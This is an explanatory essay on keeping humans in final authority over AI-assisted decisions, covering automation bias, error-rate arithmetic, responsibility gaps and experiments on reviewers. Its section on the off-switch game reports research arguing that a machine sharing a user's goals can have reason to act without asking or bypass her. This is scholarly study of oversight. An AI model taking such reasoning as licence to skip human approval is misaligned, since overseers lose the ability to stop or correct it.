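# Keeping humans in final authority over AI-mediated decisions: verification, external evaluation and their limits

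## What does it mean for a person to have the final say over a machine?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people supervise, correct and, if necessary, overrule AI systems used in making decisions. It matters most where a decision can seriously harm someone, such as a patient, a defendant, a person claiming a benefit or people in range of a weapon. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) works through an example from radiology in detail. An AI tool analyses a CT scan of a patient's head, highlights suspect regions, gives a probability of bleeding and drafts wording for the report. The radiologist also looks at the scan, and she can accept the tool's finding, change it or ignore it. No report goes out until she signs it.

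People who write about such decisions commonly propose three principles. The first is that a person, here the radiologist, holds *final authority*, the recognised power to settle the decision, including the power to reject what the machine recommends. The second is that the machine should check the person's work rather than decide, so the radiologist reads the scan first and the software then looks for anything she has missed. The third is *external evaluation*, the testing of a system, its outputs or its operator by a party that neither built the system nor profits from its approval. Each principle depends on conditions that may not hold, such as the radiologist noticing when the tool is wrong.

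Arrangements differ in the order in which the person and the machine work. In *recommendation-first review*, the machine recommends and the *reviewer*, the person who holds final authority over its output, accepts or rejects. In a *machine check*, a person decides first and the machine looks for errors in that decision. In *independent judging*, the person and the machine each assess the same case without access to the other's answer, and a rule settles disagreements, for instance by sending a medical scan to a second radiologist. Some answers also come with a *certificate*, extra output such as a formal proof of a theorem that lets anyone check the answer without trusting whoever produced it. A diagnosis of bleeding cannot have a certificate, so somebody has to look at the scan again to check it.

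### Approving, overriding, stopping, hearing appeals, setting rules

"Final say" covers several powers. A radiologist approves a report by signing it, and nothing happens until she does. She overrides a single output when she deletes the AI tool's finding and writes her own. Stopping affects the system as a whole, as when the clinical lead suspends the tool for a type of scan after a run of errors. A patient or another doctor can appeal a report afterwards, and someone with the power to change it then reviews it. A committee sets the rules beforehand, for example by limiting the tool to certain patients or fixing the probability at which it raises an alarm.

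An institution can grant some of these powers and withhold others, and the right choice depends on the machine. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) observe that a factory robot might need a stop button, while staff using software to assess university applications might only need to be able to disregard its output and report the problem to the supplier. They also warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work.

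Engineers and lawyers usually describe these differences in terms of a loop. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person *in* the loop approves each decision, a person *on* the loop monitors and intervenes on exceptions, and a person *over* the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Approving every case is the strongest control but also the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Monitoring depends on vigilance, which fades. Reviewing aggregate performance works at any volume, but it reveals harm to individuals late.

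Writers do not use the terms for human oversight consistently. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, treats "human over the loop" and "human on the loop" as the same thing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to aviation, where the human had to prevent harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human had to authorise the action, and to machine learning, where the human supplied training data. *Humanwashing* (2026) distinguishes the everyday sense, in which a colleague who keeps someone "in the loop" only passes on information, from the engineering sense, in which the human's response feeds back into what the machine does. A manager who receives a copy of every automated decision is in the loop in the everyday sense but may have no control over those decisions.

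*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a cleaner test, which is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If the process halts, the person is a gate, which is what "in the loop" should mean. If the process continues but the person could have changed or blocked the result, the person is a switch, or "on the loop". If the radiologist leaves her desk for an hour, the reports wait for her when she is a gate and go out without her when she is a switch. A well-known scale of automation from 2000 puts these arrangements on neighbouring levels, one where the computer acts if the human approves and one where the human has a limited time to veto, as though the second were only slightly more automated. Baum and Laux think the difference is one of kind, and the radiologist example suggests they are right.

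The kind of final say a person has can vary within a single machine. In Baum and Laux's example, a self-driving car asks the driver to confirm each lane change (a gate) and picks its own route unless the driver objects (a switch). In an emergency it brakes faster than anyone could intervene, so the driver can influence the braking only by adjusting its sensitivity in advance, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory control. An institution may also move between these positions on purpose, as in *staged autonomy*, where it loosens human review step by step as the system's record accumulates.

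### What the person is there to do

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that lawmakers who require a human rarely say what purpose that person serves, and they list nine possible roles.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Put right factual errors, fit a general answer to an unusual case, counteract bias | A doctor adjusts a risk estimate that assumes a blood transfusion, because the patient refuses transfusions |
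| Resilience | Take over or shut down when the system fails | A pilot takes the controls from a faulty autopilot |
| Justificatory | Give reasons | A judge explains the length of a sentence |
| Dignitary | Treat the person affected as more than a data record | A human, not software, passes sentence |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | A physician answers for a treatment that software suggested |
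| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | An official whose presence ticks a box |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A trader approves high-speed trades one at a time |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job in human hands | A driver stays in an automated truck |
| Interface | Help others deal with the system | A service agent enters a caller's details |

The jobs given to a human overseer require different powers. To correct errors, a person must be able to change the result. To give reasons, she needs to understand how the machine reached the result, but she doesn't need the power to change it. To take the blame, she may only need to be present. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for a person who is held responsible for outcomes she could not affect. The jobs can also conflict. A human judge might be worth having for the sake of dignity even if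 her decisions are somewhat less accurate, and professionals who want to protect their posts tend to argue that they are needed to catch mistakes.

People usually think of the human's job as correcting the machine's errors, and a case from Michigan shows how badly this can go. The state's unemployment agency ran software called MIDAS that, without any human involvement, accused claimants of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. Where a person had reviewed the case, 44% were still wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed from the start, so the gap does not measure what the reviewers contributed, but they were not correcting much if nearly half the accusations they let through were false.

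### Formal and real authority

A person can have every right to reject a recommendation and still hardly influence what happens. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) developed a theory of this problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what is decided. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information.

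A reviewer might receive 50 files a day, each with a machine's recommendation, and have time to investigate five. She signs all 50, but only in those five does she know enough to agree or disagree on the merits. She signs the other 45 knowing only what the machine recommends, because rejecting some of them blindly would probably do harm. She has formal authority over every decision but real authority over only about a tenth of them. She need not be lazy to work this way, since in Aghion and Tirole's model a badly informed superior does best to rubber-stamp, for fear of picking something worse.

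The model also puts a price on the arrangement. A superior investigates successfully with probability *E* and then gets her preferred outcome, worth *B*. Otherwise she relies on a subordinate, who is informed with probability *e* and proposes what suits him, which is worth on average only α*B* to her. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how far their interests agree. Before counting the cost of her own effort, she can expect

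*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

If *E* is one in ten and the subordinate is always informed, the superior gets 95.5% of the best possible result when α is 0.95, so she loses little by lacking real authority. When α is 0.5, she gets 55%. For a machine, α would stand for how closely the goal its designers chose matches the one the reviewer is supposed to protect. The analogy has limits, since much of the paper concerns how a subordinate's ambition responds to being overruled, and software has no career ambitions. The part about information applies to machines well enough, as do overload and urgency, two of the conditions that Aghion and Tirole say shift real authority downwards.

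"About a tenth" is a share of the decisions, not of the harm they cause. If the reviewer picks her five files at random, she will find about a tenth of the machine's errors at best. If something helps her pick the doubtful files, those five may contain most of the errors.

Police in Durham, England, worked under a similar division from 2017. Their software sorted suspects by risk of reoffending and officers made the final decision, but they frequently followed the software. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, cites the case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The EDPS argues that a decision is in effect automated if the operator accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing other evidence, and many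 experiments have tried to measure it.

A person may also have little choice but to follow the machine. Baum and Laux describe a surgeon who operates with an augmented-reality display that marks tissue boundaries and risk zones. She could not form the same judgement without the display, so she has little to check it against if it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues turn such worries into four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to make a difference, enough knowledge of the situation, control over one's own actions (including the ability to stay attentive through a dull shift), and the intention to do the job properly. The right to sign off on a decision secures at most the first of these.

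### Oversight as a way of reducing harm

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By this standard, a radiologist who signs everything unread has final authority but provides no oversight. Baum and Laux conclude the same about a person who clicks "approve" without judging, but Kevin Baum co-wrote both papers, as well as the one by Sterz and colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

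Effective human oversight can mean three things, each more demanding than the last. *Handover* requires only that a person can take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. *Error detection* requires her to recognise bad outputs and decide whether to override them. *Synergy* requires her to intervene on the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone. At its fullest, the person and the system perform better together than either would alone, which is also called *complementarity*.

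Several people can share the final say over a machine. In the real-time layer, the radiologist corrects the report on the patient in front of her. In the systemic layer, senior colleagues and the tool's designers look across many cases for patterns that a single scan would not reveal, such as a slow decline in accuracy or a bias against one group of patients, and they retrain the tool or restrict its use. In the compliance layer, hospital officers and regulators enforce the law and the contract, and can withdraw the tool. An institution may therefore still control its machine when a reviewer has little real authority over single cases, provided that the other layers function.

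### Catching errors and adding them

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the reviewer looks for cues that reveal errors among many correct cases. Two rates describe her performance: the *catch rate* is the share of wrong recommendations she rejects, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of right recommendations she rejects.

For example, a machine might make 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 100 of them wrong. A reviewer rejects 60 of the wrong ones (a catch rate of 60%) and 90 of the 900 right ones (a false rejection rate of 10%). Because there are only two possible answers, every right recommendation she rejects becomes an error. Her review therefore raises the number of errors from 100 to 130 (40 she missed and 90 she introduced), even though she caught most of the machine's errors.

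In general, if the machine is wrong in a share *p* of cases, review reduces errors only when *p* times the catch rate exceeds (1 − *p*) times the false rejection rate. Here 0.1 × 0.6 is 0.06 and 0.9 × 0.1 is 0.09, so her review adds errors. To break even, she would have to reject no more than 60 of the 900 right answers. Her task gets harder as the machine improves. If it errs in only 20 cases out of 1,000 and her two rates stay the same, she removes 12 errors and adds 98, leaving 106. Being more suspicious would not solve the problem, because the two rates usually rise together, as Crootof and colleagues note of classification in general. She needs better information or more time with the doubtful cases.

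A plain count gives every error the same weight, but errors in medicine are seldom equally harmful. If the 60 errors she caught were all missed bleeds and the 90 she added were all false alarms, her review would do more good than harm provided that a missed bleed is more than one and a half times as harmful as a false alarm, which is almost certainly true.

Whether 130 errors is a success also depends on the comparison. Suppose the same radiologist would make 150 errors without the tool. The pair then does better than she does alone but worse than the machine. One standard is that the pair should beat the machine alone. It suits decisions that an institution could automate entirely, where human review has to be justified by its results. A weaker standard is that the pair should do at least as well as the person alone. It suits decisions that a person will make in any case, where the only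 choice is whether to give her the tool. Complementarity requires fewer than 100 errors here, and the EDPS lists the belief that human-machine pairs simply work better as a common mistake about oversight. Both standards measure accuracy, so they don't address whether a defendant deserves a human judge.

The weaker test can also become easier to pass over time because of *deskilling*, the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided after a machine has taken it over. If radiologists who have used the tool for years now make 200 errors without it, a pair that makes 180 errors passes the test, even though the department made only 150 before it bought the software.

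## Why should a person have the last word, and where is the case weak?

A reviewer who adds more errors than she removes may still be worth having if her final authority serves a purpose other than accuracy. The four main arguments for giving her the last word are that somebody must answer for the outcome, that the state owes people a human decision, that a machine may be wrong about what people want, and that public power should stay with officials whom the public can remove.

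### Someone must answer for the outcome

When an ordinary product causes harm, it is usually clear whom to blame. If a candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias traced both judgements to the principle that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. Machines that keep learning while in use weaken that control. In one of his examples, the lifts in an office tower adapt to traffic, and one day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias calls the result a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which nobody had enough control to be fairly blamed.

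The gap is most troubling in war. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The programmers could not control what it learned, and the commanding officer did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would make no sense unless it could suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too immature to be blamed. He holds that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for its deaths, since we owe our enemies and their grieving relatives at least that much. He concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

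Giving a person final authority seems to close the gap in responsibility, but that person also needs control over the decision. An officer who examines a target and approves the strike is responsible for it, even if she judges badly. Sparrow points out that a fighter pilot may depend on software to identify hostile aircraft, and he doubts that we can simply blame the pilot when the software is wrong. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the pilot has formal authority, but much of the real authority has passed to the software.

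Matthias also dismisses having an expert verify every output as the "trivial solution". His example is a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist, where having an expert who could check the program would make it unnecessary. His objection is weaker for a hospital that already employs radiologists and buys software to help them work faster.

A more serious problem is that a person may take the blame without having had control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its title from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in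 a crucial tank, and the instrument the operators used instead gave a misleading reading. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a newspaper headline attributed the accident primarily to "human error". The operators had made the accident worse, but they had acted on the information the designers gave them.

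The same thing can happen to someone whose only job is to supervise. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the automatic braking that the car's manufacturer had fitted. The safety driver was partly to blame, because she was streaming a television programme. But Htin recounts in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Htin describes a similar bind for social workers who use predictive software. If they override it and a tragedy follows, people blame them for ignoring the data, and if they follow it and it discriminates, people blame them for that too.

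Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and journalists and plaintiffs blamed the manufacturer. Elish thinks this was partly because the operators had no way of seeing the malfunction, and because investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became public.

Someone may also be held responsible without anyone having the last word on each action. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, a reply to Sparrow, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, which a person of high standing accepts in advance for whatever an autonomous device does. A general who volunteers for this is in a better moral position than a driver who learns only after a crash that the blame is hers. But if the general cannot control the device either, his promise ensures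 only that there is someone to punish. The argument from responsibility therefore supports human final authority where the person has the information and time to use it, and is otherwise a better argument for holding designers and managers to account.

### A right to a human decision

Many governments, including those of Canada, China and the United States, have endorsed a right to a human decision. *The right to human decision* distinguishes three forms this right might take: a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, to opt out and have a human decide from the start, or to exclude machines from certain kinds of decision.

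A person with the last word can catch a machine's mistakes. In Arkansas, an automated background check wrongly flagged a woman named Catherine Taylor, and she was refused federal housing assistance. The error came to light only because one conscientious employee looked into it. A person can also listen to facts that were not among the software's inputs, and can make an exception when a rule produces an absurd result. Leaving the decision to a person is also a matter of respect. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations, so humans' poor decisions are not enough to justify replacing them.

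In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examines these claims and rejects the general right. He denies that human decisions always respect people more than machine decisions do. A welfare applicant may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in a few minutes and may simply dislike her. She might find an impersonal machine less humiliating. Human decisions also don't guarantee an explanation that the person affected can follow, since a criminal court can baffle an untrained defendant as much as an algorithm does. Huq suspects that the wish for a human decision-maker is partly a habit that our children will not share. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* likewise suggests that people may one day demand decisions by machine.

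Huq also doubts that appeals would mostly help people like Catherine Taylor. If only people whom the machine has turned down may appeal to a human, some of them will deserve to win, but others, whom he calls the "Elizabeth Taylors", will not, and they may give false information. The reviewer cannot easily tell the two groups apart, so she will reverse some correct refusals. Wealth and education may also determine who appeals at all. Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one that meets standards of accuracy and fairness.

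This argument is weaker than it seems, because undeserving people also appeal against human officials, sometimes successfully, and few would abolish those appeals. Its strength also depends on what the reviewer has to do. The employee in Arkansas only had to discover that a record was wrong, which a person can often do by making a phone call. She did not have to predict anyone's behaviour better than a machine could. Huq's worry applies more strongly when the reviewer has to reassess a risk, such as the chance that a defendant will commit another crime.

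### Correcting a machine that may have the wrong goal

People rarely manage to write down everything they want, so a machine may follow its instructions competently and still do harm. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple game to examine when such a machine has reason to let a person stop it. A robot is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*, which is negative if the action is harmful. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, but it does not know *U*. It can act at once, switch itself off, or ask her whether to go ahead.

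Acting at once is worth the average of the possible values, *E*[*U*], and switching off is worth 0. If the robot asks a human who knows *U* and judges perfectly, she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. The result is therefore *U* or 0, whichever is larger, and asking is worth

*E*[max(*U*, 0)].

Since max(*U*, 0) is always at least *U* and at least 0, its average is at least *E*[*U*] and at least 0. Asking is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the action might turn out either good or bad. For the same reason, free information in general cannot hurt someone who uses it well.

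For example, an action might be worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting without asking is worth 7 − 6 = 1, while asking a perfect judge is worth 7, because she allows the good action and blocks the bad one. If she instead errs at a rate ε in both kinds of case, asking is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.3 × 20 × ε = 7 − 13ε.

This is more than 1 as long as ε is below 6/13, or about 46%. Even a judge who is barely better than a coin toss is worth asking here, because the machine achieves so little by acting alone.

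The condition becomes much stricter if we account for the judge's time or if the machine improves. If we deduct 3 for her time on each review, her error rate must be below 3/13, or about 23%. If we deduct more than 6, even a perfect judge is not worth asking. If the machine's proposals are good 95% of the time, acting alone is worth 8.5 and asking is worth 9.5 − 10.5ε, so a judge who errs in more than about 9.5% of cases does more harm than good even with no deduction for her time.

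A single error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake, which is a more favourable assumption about human judgement. They still find cases where a machine should not defer. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the child cannot judge how well it is driving. More generally, a machine that is certain of what the human wants has no reason to defer unless the human never errs. Designers cannot solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use.

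The game also assumes that the human knows everything that matters. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or new version of the operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely.

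| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to say yes on the new version and no on the old, which gives an average value of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better if it runs old-version code without asking, since that can lose only 1, and asks only about new-version code. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So a machine that shares the user's goals can have good reason to bypass her, even though she is perfectly rational.

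Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side has all the information the other has, it can decide alone without any loss. A person can therefore safely keep the last word over a machine that starts with more information, if the machine can pass on everything it has observed. This is easy when the machine has to pass on one fact about a piece of code, but hard when it has to pass on a thousand-page case file and the reviewer has five minutes.

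### Power that the public can take back

When a government jails someone or stops her benefits, it acts in the public's name. The public keeps some control by voting out, dismissing or impeaching the people responsible, but it cannot vote out software. If officials merely pass on the results of a system they do not understand, voters may not know whose policy they are rejecting. This argument does not depend on officials making better decisions. Most people would object to being ruled by a dictator even if he decided more cases correctly than an elected government.

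Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to pressure from residents and returned to human decisions, after which it found such pipes far less often. Huq mentions the case as an example of public anxiety about machines, but it also bears on legitimacy, because the residents got the process they wanted even though it was much less accurate.

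The argument from legitimacy is stronger as a case for human control over rules and systems than for human approval of every decision. Flint's residents could control the tool without a person approving each excavation, as long as the city government would withdraw it when they objected. Legislatures routinely change people's rights and obligations without hearing each of them individually, so elected officials could in principle set the rules for a machine and leave single cases to it. Voters also cannot remove many of the people who now decide individual cases, such as federal judges in the United States, who hold office for life.

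A more demanding version holds that the law has a moral claim on citizens only if they can take part personally in decisions about them. Huq finds this unconvincing, but admits he has no complete answer because he does not offer a full theory of what makes a state legitimate. Even this version requires someone who listens, and a reviewer who only reads a score does not do that.

### Experts often predict worse than simple rules

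In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what people will do. In *clinical prediction* an expert weighs the facts of a case in her head, while in *statistical prediction* a formula combines them in the same way every time. Meehl expected formulas to be more accurate. Grove and colleagues pooled the research in 2000 and found that, on average, they were. In criminal justice, Huq cites research by Kleinberg and colleagues on bail, and a study of domestic violence cases which found that using a machine could have cut the share of repeat offenders among released defendants from 20% to 10%.

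A weakness of such comparisons is that researchers have to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, because nobody can observe it. A judge may also care about things other than the outcome the formula predicts, such as whether a defendant would lose her job if jailed. Huq limits his claim to tasks that both people and machines can perform, and excludes questions of cause and effect and of moral judgement.

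Human decisions also vary with who makes them. Federal judges in the United States had to follow sentencing guidelines, which worked like a simple algorithm, until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences between judges then grew sharply, and one study found that a defendant assigned to a harsh judge might receive an extra six months. Some studies also found larger racial disparities. Some differences between sentences may reflect relevant facts that judges noticed and the guidelines left out, but it is hard to see how being assigned a particular judge by chance could justify six more months in prison.

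A less accurate person can still improve on a more accurate machine if she knows when to overrule it. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives the example of a diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. If each diagnosis is a yes or a no and their errors are independent, a doctor and the tool will disagree in 26 cases out of 100. The tool will be right in 18 of them and the doctor in 8. If she overrules it every time they disagree, the final diagnosis will be right in 80% of cases, the same as without the tool. To improve on the tool, she needs some sign of which disagreements she is right about, and studies of human reviewers suggest that people often struggle to tell.

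### A human who makes a bad system look safe

A reviewer may do harm even if she never changes a decision, because her presence reassures people. In-Mind reports strong evidence that people are more willing to accept an AI system when a human is involved. Patients may assume that a doctor can explain or correct a diagnosis, even if she can do neither.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, made the best-known version of this criticism in 2022. As *Humanwashing* summarises it, policies that require human oversight assume without evidence that people can oversee algorithms effectively. An agency can then adopt a flawed system and avoid responsibility for the harm by pointing to the person who reviews its output. The paper's title, modelled on "greenwashing", refers to language about human involvement that puts a system in the best possible light without disclosing its drawbacks.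 Some European data protection rights apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company can benefit from adding a human and saying little about what that person does.

A plan in Nevada shows how an agency might discourage disagreement with software without forbidding it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes software that would draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence, cutting the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign the draft if they agreed with it. Otherwise, they would have to revise it, and the agency would investigate the discrepancy. The investigations could help the agency find faults in the software, but a busy referee would have an obvious reason to sign.

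Green's criticism means that an agency should have to show what its reviewers contribute before it cites them as a safeguard, though it does not show that human authority is worthless. The time allowed for review also matters. If a proper review takes three hours, an agency that allows that long will decide fewer cases or hire more staff, and claimants may wait longer for money they need. Allowing only five minutes saves money, but reviewers may then do little more than sign the decision.

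### Which arguments need an accurate person?

The argument from error correction depends entirely on accuracy, so evidence that people judge badly can defeat it. The right to contest a decision depends partly on accuracy, because an appeal does little for a deserving claimant if the reviewer cannot recognise a good case. Responsibility requires control over the decision, dignity requires real attention to the person affected, and legitimacy requires power that the public can withdraw. None of these requires the person to judge better than the machine, but a reviewer who signs files unread provides little of any of them.

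Reasons for human authority that do not depend on accuracy can still outweigh some loss of accuracy. In the earlier example, suppose a decision by a human is worth 2 in itself, whatever she decides. It would then be better to defer to her as long as her error rate stayed below 8/13, or about 62%, even if she was wrong more often than right. Errors also fall on people with rights, which complicates the objection that a right cannot be weighed against accuracy. A defendant whom a judge jails needlessly may not feel that a human decision has protected her dignity. Anyone who prefers the less accurate judge on principle should be willing to say roughly how many extra mistakes of this kind would be too many.

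## Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

When people see a machine's recommendation before making their own judgment, they catch some of its mistakes but also reject a good deal of its correct advice. Results vary widely. Doctors in one experiment caught just over half of the wrong recommendations, while radiologists in a study of brain scans rejected nearly all of the AI's false alarms.

### Three ways to misuse advice

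Suppose an AI tool reports no bleeding on a head scan that shows a small bleed. A radiologist with automation bias skims the images because the tool has already analyzed them.

*Anchoring* can mislead even a reviewer who studies every image. She starts from the tool's answer and takes a faint white patch for a flaw in the image because that fits what she expects.

*Under-reliance* is the opposite failure, where she dismisses a bleed that the tool correctly reported. Researchers often call this algorithm aversion, or alert fatigue in medical settings (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026, *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*). Automation bias and anchoring lower the catch rate, while under-reliance raises the false rejection rate, so a remedy for one can worsen another.

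People can waste a very good AI tool by relying on it too little. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), five cardiologists assessed 200 heart ultrasounds, half of which showed a severely narrowed aortic valve. The tool flagged all 100 severe cases and 18 of the other 100. The cardiologists found 79.4% of the severe cases without the tool and 83.8% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. None of them consistently accepted its advice, though they finished about a quarter faster with it. One of the researchers works for the tool's maker, which has an interest in blaming the doctors, but the doctors did miss severe cases that the tool had flagged.

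### A machine that slowly breaks down

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what happens when a reliable AI system becomes unreliable. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI system. They described the system as 96% accurate, but had edited its recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block of ten sounds, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, the picture on the screen came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

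Half of the participants saw each recommendation before they listened. The others had to listen, give an answer and rate their confidence before they saw the recommendation, and could then change their answer. Psychologists call this *cognitive forcing* because it forces people to think about the case for themselves. Unlike in independent judging, the person can still defer to the machine.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Since every recommendation in the last block was wrong, the catch rate there was also 58%. In the first block, participants would have scored 90% by accepting every recommendation. To score only 81%, they must have rejected between about 10% and 21% of the correct recommendations, depending on how often they caught the single wrong one. In the other three blocks, they did better than the machine but worse than participants did unaided.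 Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, 18 said so.

In the last block, the participants who had judged first were right 52% of the time, against 65% for the others. Their first answers were better on average than their final ones, so some of them must have abandoned a correct answer after seeing a wrong recommendation. With 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it is a good reason not to rely on the practice as a safeguard.

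The participants who judged first grew less confident in their first answers from block to block, although those answers stayed about as accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led doctors to question their own judgement instead of the machine's, which may explain why they gave up correct answers.

That would have been a reasonable response to a single case. Suppose a doctor who is right 75% of the time believes that the machine is right 96% of the time, and that their errors are independent. She should expect to disagree with it in 27 cases out of 100 and to be right in only 3 of those, so it makes sense for her to defer. But if the machine is always wrong, she will disagree with it in 75 cases out of 100, because they differ whenever she is right. The warning sign is the number of disagreements, which a doctor can easily overlook when working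 case by case. A hospital that logged disagreements could notice it without knowing who was right.

The experiment has several limits. More than a third of the participants were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. Everyone worked in a quiet room with almost no information about the patient. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness might explain part of the decline, although unaided accuracy did not fall. The last block also introduced two changes at once, useless advice and mismatched pictures. Few real malfunctions are so complete.

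### What happens on average

People working with a good machine often do worse than it would have done alone, as these participants did in the first block. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled over 100 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combinations did worse than whichever was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The effect is small, but it is the opposite of what someone would expect if they thought a human reviewer would improve on the machine.

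Within that average, combining people with the AI improved performance when the people were better on their own, but adding a person made the result worse when the AI was better. Institutions have most reason to adopt an AI when it outperforms their staff, which is also when the staff are least likely to improve its decisions.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) uses AI agents to search for new experiments, extract the results and update the pooled estimate, following a protocol registered in advance. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. The problem has therefore not gone away with newer experiments, but the two intervals overlap, so this does not show that people have become worse at using advice.

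Both analyses use the demanding standard of complementarity, so a team that falls short of it may still do much better than the person alone.

### Overruling a biased machine

Reviewers are also supposed to stop a machine from discriminating. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do, with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. First, 528 members of the public played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, to represent work, and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers then trained "generic" AI models to predict who would do well from characteristics that included gender and nationality, and "fair" models that left those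 two out. The generic models favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with advice from a fair model, a generic model or no model. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. The researchers told those advised by the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Even when the model's advice clearly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. They followed the fair and the discriminatory models equally often. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either model.

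This reluctance did not prevent discrimination. Without advice, the professionals favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men. The generic model also made them less likely to choose Italians. Advice that people usually disregard can still shift the overall result if it always pushes in the same direction. Reviewers can prevent this only by rejecting discriminatory recommendations more often than others, but these professionals rejected good and bad advice at much the same rate.

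German professionals also tended to favour Germans, and Italian professionals to favour Italians. The fair model did not remove this bias. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, people saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. A reviewer with that attitude will probably not object to a machine that discriminates in the way the employer prefers.

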